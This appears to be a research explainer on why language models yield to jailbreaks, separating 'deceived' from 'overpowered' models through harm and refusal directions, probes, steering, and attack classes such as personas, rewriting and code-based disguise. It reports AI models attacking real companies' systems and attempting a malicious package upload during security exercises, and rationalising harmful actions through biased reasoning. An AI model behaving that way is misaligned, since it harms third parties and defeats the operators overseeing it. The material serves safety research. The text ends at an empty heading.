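# Deceived or overpowered: what happens in a language model when context leads it to produce harmful output

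## What separates a deceived model from an overpowered one?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. To turn it into a chat model, they train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and then to avoid harmful output, which includes refusing some requests. In that last stage, called safety training, human raters or another model compare candidate answers, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. When a user requests help with a fraud, the preferred answer is a refusal.

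A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. In "competing objectives", the input makes the model's training to obey and to continue text plausibly conflict with its safety training. In "mismatched generalization", the model understands the input well enough to answer, but safety training never covered that kind of input. Attacks built on these two ideas got past GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023, on more than 96% of the harmful requests in the test. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers still start from the two explanations. Both explanations concern training and behaviour, and they leave open whether the model failed to recognise that it was helping with something harmful, or recognised it and helped anyway.

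A model's context is all the text it has when it produces its next word. This can include the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the application), the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies, documents, and the results of tools such as a web search. Some of this text carries more authority than the rest. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets out a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply. The October 2026 revision also covers how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform a model's view of what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If the context includes a claim that a bank has approved something, the model can check it only against the rest of the context, what its tools return and what it learned in training.

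### Two ways to end up complying

In a mild example, a user asks a chat model to draft a message that will get a bank customer to give up their account details, and the model refuses. The user adds something to the context and asks again, and the model writes the message.

A deceived model complies because its context gave it a false picture of the facts or hid the harm, and it would have refused had it seen the facts correctly. The second condition matters more, because a model might accept a false story but would have produced the harmful output without it. That model does not count as deceived, since the story does not explain why it complied.

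An overpowered model detects the harm but complies because something else in its processing outweighs or blocks refusal. Courts and moral philosophers similarly distinguish acting in ignorance from acting under pressure.

"Belief" here means a state that tracks evidence and guides action. For example, a model believes that the bank approved the message if evidence about approval changes some internal state, and that state changes what the model does. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs in any sense richer than this functional one, but the tests below rely only on the functional one.

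Deception and overpowering each take two forms. A deceived model may understand the request but hold a false belief about the situation. For example, it may recognize that the message it is asked to write collects account details, but believe that the bank ordered it for a security exercise. Or the model may have read nothing false, but the wording disguises what the message is for, so the model never detects a harm to weigh. Correcting the first mistake takes a fact about the world, while correcting the second takes a plain description of the request.

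An overpowered model has harm recognition, the internal state that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, but this state may fail to trigger a refusal. Alternatively, there may be a push towards refusal that a stronger push towards compliance outweighs.

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found both forms while studying a different question. They used the activations of one older open model, Vicuna 13B, to measure how harmful it registered a request to be. Activations are the numbers a model computes for each piece of text at each layer. Most of the effective jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness reading sharply. Two types that asked for the answer in a particular format left it fairly high, and the model still often complied. Ball and colleagues suggested that the model either recognizes the harm but never learned to refuse in that format (blocked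 refusal), or has a drive to follow instructions that dominates (harm outweighed). They could not tell which explanation was right from their experiment. Their main result is also uncertain because the direction in the activations that they used for harmfulness can itself switch refusal on and off, so a low reading might mean weaker refusal rather than weaker harm recognition. Later researchers look for separate harmfulness and refusal directions.

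*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of an attack on the opening of the model's reply, provides a cleaner case of blocked refusal. On one small model, the attack cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%, although the model's activations while reading those requests separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly. The attack acts only after the model has read the request, so it could not have altered that reading. The result therefore shows that the model had registered the harm before it answered, but not what it registered while writing. When the researchers weakened the attack so that the model refused only some requests, the strength of the harm signal during reading modestly predicted which ones it refused, which looks more like the harm being outweighed than refusal being blocked. Blocking and outweighing may be two ends of a scale, with the harm counting for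 less as the attack gets stronger.

### When the model helps to mislead itself

A third possibility is that the model partly creates the false belief itself. Suppose the user mentions only that they "work with banks". The model reasons that this must be a security exercise, that such exercises need realistic messages, and that the bank has presumably agreed. Then it writes the message. Nobody gave the model this false belief, but the context didn't rule it out.

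Biased reasoning is reading evidence selectively so that it favours an action the model is already inclined to take. The term comes from Anthropic, which used it in September 2026 to describe incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* had used the phrase "motivated reasoning".

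One way to detect the bias is to have the model judge the same evidence outside the exercise. An internal research model at Anthropic spent a long stretch of one exercise working out whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided it was a replica. In its reasoning at the time, it labelled 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system. Anthropic then showed the same pieces, one at a time, to a separate instance of the model that had no exercise to finish, and that instance labelled 66% that way. So the model could read the evidence better than it did during the exercise. The comparison doesn't establish a motive, since some of the gap might come from a reasonable wish to fit new evidence to an earlier conclusion.

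Biased reasoning falls between the two cases. If the model's conclusion guides its action, the model is acting on a false belief, as a deceived model does, but it was inclined to act before it formed that belief. How much the model recognizes the harm can also vary. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), a study of models that reason before they answer, uses its title term only for a model that clearly understands a request to be harmful and still rationalizes fulfilling it, which is close to being overpowered. Anthropic's term covers both this case and a model that has talked itself out of seeing the harm.

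### The correction test

Based on these definitions, researchers could test whether a model was deceived or overpowered by giving it the true facts and checking whether the harmful behaviour stops. The behaviour should stop if the model was deceived, because it complied by mistake, but continue if the model was overpowered, because it had already detected the harm and the facts add little.

Anthropic ran a very similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.7. In one exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's chat application, but it came across a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that too. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged that the company was real and treated it as part of the exercise. The researchers used resampling, which meant restarting the model many times from points in the recorded transcript, sometimes after editing what it had just read,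 and counting how often it continued the attack.

Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of restarts with no edit. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%), which is expected if the model already believed the company was real. A banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of the remaining cases the model read material but did not tamper with it. A note from the operator prohibiting access lowered the rate to zero. By this test, the model was mostly deceived, because it had been acting on a mistaken belief about permission.

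The banner is better evidence than the note, because the note forbids access and so gives an order as well as information. An overpowered model might obey the new order without having learned anything from it. The cleanest correction supplies the missing fact without adding a command, and leaves the rest of the context unchanged.

A correction can also fail because it is too weak. In another of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to a public software repository while describing the internet around it as simulated. At one decision point, adding signs that the systems were real raised the share of restarts in which the model wrote that they might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead at about the same rate, around 45%. Taken alone, that looks like an overpowered model. When the researchers then added a line stating that the host was live on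 the public internet, the uploads by that route stopped completely, although in 22% of restarts the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A model that has conceded only that the systems "might" be real can still act on the possibility that they aren't. A failed correction is therefore weak evidence that a model is overpowered until researchers have also tried one that the model can't interpret as leaving the action harmless.

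Timing also matters. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing it read, and 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder.

### Why one transcript rarely settles the matter

The internal research model that had mistaken the internet for a replica eventually recognized the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. This outcome was mostly luck. When restarted from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The real name did have some influence, since the rate fell to zero when an invented name replaced it. But a model's output involves chance, so a single transcript that appears to show a deceived model learning the truth and behaving well doesn't show how often the model would do so.

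A transcript records only what the model did, even if it comes out the same way every time. Whether the model was deceived depends on what it would have done had it seen the facts correctly, and finding that out takes an experiment.

The model's stated reasons also can't establish whether it was deceived or overpowered. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed. A model that sincerely believed the targets were simulated could write the same explanation as one making up an excuse.

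### One request, five settings

The bank message shows what each account predicts. The user can ask for it without added context, falsely claim that the bank authorized it as a test, ask for it as part of a story in which a character needs it, disguise the wording to obscure its purpose, or pressure the model to comply.

| Setting | Account | Harm recognition | Refusal | Correction test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
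| Bare request | Both | Strong | Model refuses | Nothing to correct |
| False authorization | Deceived | Request seems permitted | Not triggered | Learns there is no approved test: stops |
| | Overpowered | Strong | Blocked or outweighed | Carries on |
| Inside a story | Deceived | Message seems to be a prop | Not triggered | Learns a real customer will receive it: stops |
| | Overpowered | Strong | Blocked or outweighed | Carries on |
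| Disguised wording | Deceived | Weak or absent | Not triggered | Reads a plain description of the request: stops |
| | Overpowered | Strong | Blocked | Carries on |
| Pressure to comply | Deceived | Weakened by the pressure | Not triggered | Reads a plain statement of the harm: stops |
| | Overpowered | Strong | Outweighed | Carries on |

The false authorization row is harder to test than some others, because harm recognition alone may not be enough. A model that wrongly believes the bank has agreed may still recognize that the message is of a harmful kind. A strong harm reading would then fit both accounts, and the correction test would be needed to tell them apart.

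When a request is disguised by its wording, the researcher has to add a plain description of it while keeping the disguised version in the prompt. Replacing the disguised version with a plain one also removes the unfamiliar form, so a model whose refusal was blocked by that form will refuse just as a deceived model would.

The deceived account is weakest when the user relies on pressure, because the user has asserted nothing false. It is not quite ruled out, because in Ball and colleagues' experiment, instructions that forbade the usual wording of a refusal also lowered the harm reading. The caveat about what that reading measured applies here too.

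For the story, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) reports a pattern closer to the overpowered row. Across three model families, the internal contrast between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong where the model read the request but weakened just before its answer began.

Both accounts can also be true of a single reply at different moments. *HARC* (2026), which tracked harmfulness and refusal signals separately, found one class of attacks that suppressed refusal but left the harm signal intact, a second that made the request register as harmless, and a third that suppressed both signals. In the second class, the harm signal came back strongly once the model was writing its answer. Such a model is deceived when it starts writing the bank message, but it becomes overpowered if it registers the message's purpose by the second sentence and finishes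 it anyway.

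## How can a model's recognition of harm be measured apart from its refusal?

A refusal rate measures how often a model declines requests, but not whether it recognized the harm in the ones it answered. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests written in code, explains why this matters. If an encoding only blocks refusal, developers need to repair the link between harm recognition and refusal, but if it hides the harm, they need more or better safety data. The researchers took measurements inside the model to find out which was happening, but listed the attempt as a defect of their study instead of a finding.

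### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds an update to it. Part of the update brings in information from earlier tokens, and part transforms what the vector already holds. The vector at a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model, each activation has 4,096 numbers.

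A token's activation can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so studying how a model represents a whole request requires reading activations at the request's last token or later. Chat applications wrap each message in a chat template, fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Researchers can therefore read activations at the user's last token or at one of the few template tokens that follow it.

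The usual way to find a direction is to collect harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at one layer and one token position, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

Dividing v by its length gives a direction u of length 1. For any new activation x, researchers can then do three things:

- read the direction: score = x · u
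- add it: x′ = x + αv, where α sets the strength
- remove it: x′ = x − (x · u)u

Here x · u means multiplying the matching numbers in x and u and summing the results. Comparing a score with a threshold is a simple probe. Other probes learn their weights from labelled examples. Adding and removing a direction are both forms of steering.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two harmless ones produce (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is v = (3, 4). Dividing v by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). A new request produces (5, 5), and its score is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4, so the new request looks harmful. Removing the direction from (5, 5) means subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8). The result is (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero. Adding v to the harmless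 activation (2, 0) gives (5, 4), which matches one of the harmful examples.

A second direction, (4, −3), is at right angles to v. Adding it to the activation (2, 0) gives (6, −3), which is a long way from (2, 0) but still scores 1.2 on u. If refusal lay along this second direction, researchers could switch refusal on without changing the harm score. They measure how closely two directions align by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

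### One direction for refusal, then several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models. The models normally refused nearly all of a set of 100 harmful requests. Removing one direction from the activations at every layer and token made them refuse less often and produce unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests.

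Later work also found that directions control refusal, but cast doubt on whether there is only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for more such directions, requiring that removing one barely affect the reading on another. They found several, each less effective than the last but still better than a random direction. They acknowledged that either the search gets harder or a model has only a limited number of these directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because the model lacks an ability, and found that each had its own direction. Steering along any of them still gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, so the different kinds seem to share an underlying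 mechanism.

The causal result also holds up against the concern that any large enough steering intervention might make a model refuse. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) inserted text that made eight models refuse more, then subtracted each model's own refusal direction. This reversed between 41% and 92% of the increase, and subtracting half as much always had a smaller effect. Random directions of the same size changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points.

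None of this establishes what the direction represents. The model refuses the harmful requests in a typical data set and answers the harmless ones, so subtracting the averages could yield a direction for harm, for refusal or for a blend of the two. Researchers often assumed that the direction represented harmfulness as well as refusal, and used it to detect harmful requests. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions were almost identical in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, with a cosine similarity of 0.977 when he computed both at the end of the user's request. He discounted the figure because he had built the two directions from overlapping sets of requests.

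### Two tokens, four groups of requests

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished recognition of harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that models accept and harmless ones that they refuse. They first found that chat models refused significantly fewer harmful requests when they deleted the template tokens that follow the user's request. Those tokens contain no information about what the user wants, so the result suggested that, at least in some cases, refusal forms after the model has finished processing the request.

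They therefore compared the model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer begins. Both can draw on the complete request.

They then sorted requests without jailbreaks into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmful but accepted, and harmless but refused. The first two groups, where the model behaved as intended, each formed a cluster of activations. They wanted to know which cluster the model's mistakes, the other two groups, would fall into.

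Zhao and colleagues compared models' hidden states for two kinds of mistake, accepting a harmful request and refusing a harmless one. At the last instruction token, accepted harmful requests were closer to refused harmful ones, and refused harmless requests were closer to accepted harmless ones. At the last prompt token, requests instead grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, but only the last instruction token grouped both kinds of mistake by harm in every model they studied.

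To put numbers on this, they scored each activation by how much more it resembled one cluster than the other:

belief score = similarity to the refused harmful cluster − similarity to the accepted harmless cluster

Similarity here means cosine similarity averaged over the middle layers. An activation with a similarity of 0.8 to the first cluster and 0.5 to the second would score +0.3. The score measures harmfulness at the last instruction token and refusal at the last prompt token. The two scores sometimes differed. On jailbreak prompts, the refusal score was negative overall, but the harmfulness score stayed high for some of them.

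"Belief" is a strong word for this. The score shows which past requests an activation resembles. A belief in the functional sense must also guide what the model does, and clustering can't establish that. Zhao and colleagues raised another explanation that clustering can't rule out. The last prompt token may encode harmfulness too, and the model may have misclassified the requests it handled wrongly. Activations would then cluster by behaviour because the behaviour followed from the misclassification.

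### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

The first attempt to decide between these explanations by steering was inconclusive. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and added it to the activations of harmless requests, which the model then refused. Adding the refusal direction also made the model refuse them. The two directions were distinct, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but they had the same visible effect.

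That is to be expected if a model that registers harm goes on to refuse. A genuine harmfulness direction should therefore be able to switch refusal on and off, so Ball and colleagues' direction isn't disqualified by doing so. To measure recognition apart from refusal, researchers need a case in which registering harm and refusing lead the model to produce different words.

The reply inversion task measures recognition of harm separately from refusal. The researchers describe a request instead of making it, then ask, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The right answer is "No" for a request to bake a cake and "Certainly" for a request to build a bomb. "No", which normally signals refusal, here means that the request is harmless.

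| Input | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Model helps | Model refuses | Model refuses |
| Question about a harmless request | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | Added: "No" |
| Question about a harmful request | "Certainly" | Reversed: "No" | Added: "No" |

The main result was that adding the harmfulness direction generally changed the model's answer about a harmless request from "No" to "Certainly", as if the request were dangerous, while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

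Taken alone, the second half of that result is weak evidence, because the model would have answered "No" even if the direction had no effect. The bottom row, from the slides that Zhao and colleagues presented, is stronger because the refusal direction turned a correct "Certainly" into "No". If that direction made requests register as more harmful, it should have reinforced "Certainly". The harmfulness direction can't simply be pushing the model towards agreeable words either, because it produces refusals on ordinary requests. So the harmfulness direction seems to change the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction changes what the model says.

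Attempts to repeat this have given mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B he first got 23%, but when he matched the size of the push and compared it with a random direction, the harm direction flipped no replies and if anything moved them towards "safe". So the causal evidence is good for some models, but shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models.

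*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger support, using nearly the same question on three models. The researchers paired requests that matched in topic and sentence form but differed in intent, such as a plan for secretly growing cannabis indoors and the same plan for tomatoes. They used these pairs to compute a direction for each of 11 types of harm, then removed the part that all types share. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the remaining part of the direction for hate, harassment and violence raised the rate at which the model called harmless requests harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made it refuse only 1% of them. Adding the remaining part for illegal activity raised harm judgments by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of the time. Harm judgments can therefore rise a great deal with almost no refusal, which is the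 pattern to look for in an overpowered model.

A limit of this task is that a model might truthfully answer "Certainly" about a legitimate request on a dangerous subject, because the question is whether the request *could* cause harm.

### Where in the model to measure

The angle between the two directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and separate most clearly from layer 20 onwards. A reading at layer 12 would therefore mix the two, and a jailbreak that suppressed only refusal would appear to have weakened the model's recognition of harm as well. The same structure appeared in five model families.

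*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a cleaner separation between harm and refusal in a multilingual model. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer (cosine similarity at most 0.10), and the change grew much larger in late layers. Only *HARC* found an overlap in the middle layers, possibly because it compared harmful with harmless requests at both positions, while this study tracked the change when the model refused. In multi-turn conversations, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found harm and refusal partly distinct, and directions taken from the instruction separated harmful from harmless more reliably than those taken after it.

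### What a probe may be picking up

Probes for harm often score close to 100%, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives three reasons these scores can mislead. The probe may respond to something that merely accompanies harm, later layers may never use the information the probe detects, and a powerful enough probe can fit noise.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) document a severe case of the first problem in *False Sense of Security*. Their probes were more than 98% accurate when the test requests came from the same data sets as the training requests, but accuracy fell sharply on new data sets. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B went from 99.5% to 29% on an unfamiliar set of harmful requests. On the familiar data, a basic classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes, with most scores above 95%.

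They then replaced the harmful content of each request while keeping its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. For the Llama model, the probe labelled only about a fifth of the cleaned requests from one data set as harmless. After they paraphrased the cleaned requests, it labelled 96% correctly. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. The probes had learned trigger words and the phrasing typical of harmful data sets.

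Probes look more promising in better-designed tests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested them on prompts written to defeat keyword matching, where they clearly outperformed predictions based on the words alone. Much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The paper concludes that probes go beyond the words "only partly".

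Zhao and colleagues' direction comes from the same kind of subtraction, so it could also be detecting alarming words instead of harm. One result counts against this: harmless requests that the model wrongly refused still fell on the harmless side at the last instruction token. If alarming words had caused those refusals, a detector of alarming words should have put the requests on the harmful side. Matched pairs like Park and colleagues' also help, because they leave less difference in phrasing for the direction to pick up.

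### Present is not the same as used

Even if a probe does detect harm, the model might not use the information the probe finds. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a simple example from outside safety. On trials where a model had output the wrong answer, a probe on its final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly tested a probe for truthfulness. It split the model's activations into features and ranked them twice, by how much the probe relied on them and by how much the model's output did. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the features that both the probe and the output relied on flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

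This objection is serious for jailbreaks, because an overpowered model is supposed to have a harm signal that fails to produce a refusal, and a probe alone can't distinguish that from a signal that never influenced anything. Steering helps to distinguish them. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), the score on a direction measures whether harm can be read off, and adding or removing the direction tests whether it changes refusal. If a harm signal normally produces refusal but fails to do so under a jailbreak, that is good evidence that something between the signal and the refusal blocks or outweighs it.

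A finer test examines which information refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between matched requests, using 42 pairs with one wrongful and one innocent request each. Swapping more of the moral content moved the model's internal moral judgment further, up to 66% of the full effect, but the refusal signal levelled off at about 24%, no more than the single harm direction had produced. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore appears to depend on a narrow harm signal and not on most of what the model can judge about right and wrong, although 42 pairs were too few to measure the gap precisely. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusal moved by 85% and moral judgment by 79%.

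Removing a model's refusal direction affects its moral judgment more in some models than in others. In OLMo-3, it cut refusals from 25% to zero and left accuracy on moral judgments almost unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered accuracy from 75% to 60%, and removing random directions did not cause the same drop. An attack that suppresses refusal in a model like Llama-3.1-8B might therefore also impair its judgment, in which case the model would be neither purely deceived nor purely overpowered.

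### Refusing, or just producing the words

A reader of the forum post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that a model that says "No" in the reply inversion task is answering the question, not refusing to answer it. So perhaps the "refusal" direction doesn't control refusal.

Zhao's team replied that the name describes what the direction does in ordinary use, and that it may encode only a shallow tendency to use words the model learned for refusing. They expected that without the two fixed answers the steered model would sometimes decline and sometimes still say something like "No". This concedes most of the objection, but it doesn't undermine the case for a separate harmfulness direction and arguably strengthens it, because a direction that mainly produces words is unlikely to be the model's assessment of harm. A low refusal score, however, may show only that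 the usual wording has become less likely, not that the model is willing to help. Many studies share this weakness because they count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot".

### Different harms, different directions

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies with the type of harm, while the refusal direction is more consistent. If so, a measurement using a harmfulness direction averaged over many types could miss a harm that the model did register, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the context had kept it from registering.

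How much this matters depends on the type of harm. Park and colleagues added the part of each direction that was specific to one type. The parts for hate and violence and for adult content strongly raised harm judgments in all three models, while those for fraud, malware and economic harm had little or no effect. A general direction therefore probably captures most of the signal for a fraudulent bank message but would miss much of it for hate speech.

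Their experiment also showed that a low cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions doesn't establish that they work independently, because directions at right angles in one layer can still affect each other by the time the model answers. They had built each specific part at right angles to the general harm direction at the layer where they added it, so adding it left the harm score at that layer unchanged, as in the toy example. But in later layers, which transform the activation further, most of the specific parts raised the general harm reading by more than random directions did.

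## Which jailbreaks hide the harm from the model, and which leave it visible?

Most studies that measure harm and refusal inside a jailbroken model cover four classes of attack. Persona instructions tell the model to play a character without restrictions. Persuasive rewriting rephrases the request to sound legitimate. Disguised requests put the harmful content into another form, such as computer code or a cipher. Optimized suffixes are strings of text, often gibberish, that an automated search finds and adds to the end of a request.

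An attack that deceives the model should lower its harm score before it answers, while an attack that overpowers it should leave the score high.

### Three attacks, three patterns

*HARC*, published in July 2026, measured one persona attack, one rewriting attack and one code-based attack on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, at the same token positions that Zhao and colleagues used. They then scored successful jailbreak prompts.

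On Llama, the three attacks separated clearly at layer 27 of 32. Plain harmful requests scored high on both the harm and refusal directions, and harmless requests scored low on both. The persona attack left the harm score high but suppressed the refusal score. The rewriting attack pushed the harm score below that of harmless requests, while the refusal score rose. The code-based attack suppressed both scores, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

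These patterns also appear at layers other than 27. The persona prompts activated the harmfulness direction from layer 12 to layer 28, as plain harmful requests did. The rewritten prompts scored negative on it in nearly every layer, and the code-based prompts stayed near zero throughout.

The results on Qwen are less clear. The code-based prompts again overlapped with harmless ones, but the persona and rewriting prompts both scored moderate to high on both directions, with the persona prompts closer to plain harmful requests. On that evidence, rewriting did not hide the harm from Qwen. But the paper's appendix describes the negative harm score for rewriting as consistent across both models, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

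The rewriting result on Llama is also odd because the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. *HARC* suggests that the rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded text, which might explain the low harm score but not why the refusal signal failed to prevent compliance. Perhaps the refusal score in this case reflects cautious wording more than readiness to refuse.

### Harm recognition returns during the answer

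To measure how the models represented their own answers, *HARC* built a second pair of directions from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of a reply. The harm direction is the activations for harmful answers minus those for harmless answers, and the refusal direction is the activations for refusals minus those for the same harmful answers. The harmful answers were obtained by removing the original refusal direction from the models.

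On both models, the answers to the persona and rewriting attacks grouped with other harmful answers and scored high on both directions, while the answers to the code-based attack scored moderately. So even when a model represented the rewritten request as harmless, it represented harm once it was writing the answer, and a refusal signal returned. *HARC* argues that this signal comes too late to redirect an answer that the prompt has already started.

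This finding calls for caution. The researchers scored each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a signal easier to find. As with any probe, a high score doesn't establish that the model uses the information. On Qwen, the two directions for answers had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, against 0.27 on Llama, so high scores on both are closer to one finding than two. The paper is also inconsistent about the code-based attack, describing its answers as distinct from harmless answers in one place and as clustered with them in another.

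The researchers also trained the models so that harm and refusal signals would activate together. This training should help when the harm signal activates but the model fails to refuse, and should do little when the harm signal is absent. They compared this method with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Model | Before training | Ordinary refusal training | Harm and refusal coupled |
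|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a second model | Llama | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| | Qwen | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | Llama | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| | Qwen | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Code-based | Llama | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| | Qwen | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |

Coupling barely reduced the code-based attack, and the attack's prompts stayed among the harmless ones after training, which is consistent with the disguise having hidden the harm. The large drops for the other attacks are weaker evidence that the harm was visible, because ordinary refusal training did about as well in all four cases except persuasion on Qwen, where coupling did clearly better.

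But the code-based attack's success rate fell to 6% on Llama and 19% on Qwen when the researchers added training on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Is there a mechanism that all jailbreaks share?

*HARC* emphasizes the differences between attacks. In the 2026 version of their study, Ball and colleagues looked for similarities among 26 types of jailbreak, using 352 harmful requests and seven open models. For each type, they measured how the jailbreak changed the model's activations at the last instruction token, then averaged the change over 282 requests to get a "jailbreak vector".

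The vectors of successful attacks pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models that were easiest to jailbreak. The vector from an unsuccessful attack, which only translated the request into Italian, was much less similar to them.

Ball and colleagues then subtracted one attack's vector from the activations while the model processed other attacks that had worked before. On Vicuna 13B, this cut the average success rate from 100% to 13% or less, depending on the vector, while subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered it only to 66%. The vector from the gibberish suffixes lowered the rate to zero, even though the other attacks used readable text.

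To see how much of this effect came from restoring the harm signal, they removed the harmfulness direction from each vector and repeated the experiment:

| Model | Success rate after subtracting the full vector | Success rate after subtracting the vector without harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% |

In six of the seven models, the vectors became much less effective, so a weakened harm signal seems to be a large part of what these attacks share. It isn't all they share, since the reduced vectors still stopped more attacks than random ones did, and the vectors' effectiveness hardly changed on MPT 7B. The size of the drop in harm score also didn't predict how often an attack worked. An attack that asked for the answer in an unusual format lowered the score about as much as any, but worked only 33% of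 the time on Vicuna 13B. A persona attack that lowered it less on Qwen1.5 worked about 96% of the time.

Ball and colleagues' results seem to contradict *HARC* on personas, because every attack they plotted for Vicuna 13B, including personas, lowered the harm score. But they ran the tests in the middle of the network, where the harm and refusal directions may be too closely aligned to tell apart, as they are in Llama-3.1-8B. However, they built their harm direction from closely matched requests, which is a better method than *HARC*'s comparison of harmful requests with ordinary chats. Neither study rules out the other's account.

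Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, doubt that one explanation can cover all jailbreaks, or even all uses of one strategy, since a strategy that works for requests about violence may fail for cyberattacks. They take a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers, and copy features of the plain request's activations into those of the jailbroken version. Each step changes one feature at one token, and they pick the change they estimate will bring the model's first word closest to a refusal. On a Llama chat model, six changes on average were enough to make it refuse. Earlier methods, which applied each change at every token, generally failed even after 20 changes.

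This procedure resembles a correction test inside the model, because the jailbreak stays in the prompt while some of the information it obscured is put back. It can't by itself separate the two diagnoses, since a copied feature might represent refusal instead of harm. The feature's location hints at which one it represents. In early layers, the changes that mattered most were at the words of the user's request, but in later layers they were almost all at punctuation and template tokens, where other studies find the refusal signal.

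### Disguised requests and optimized suffixes

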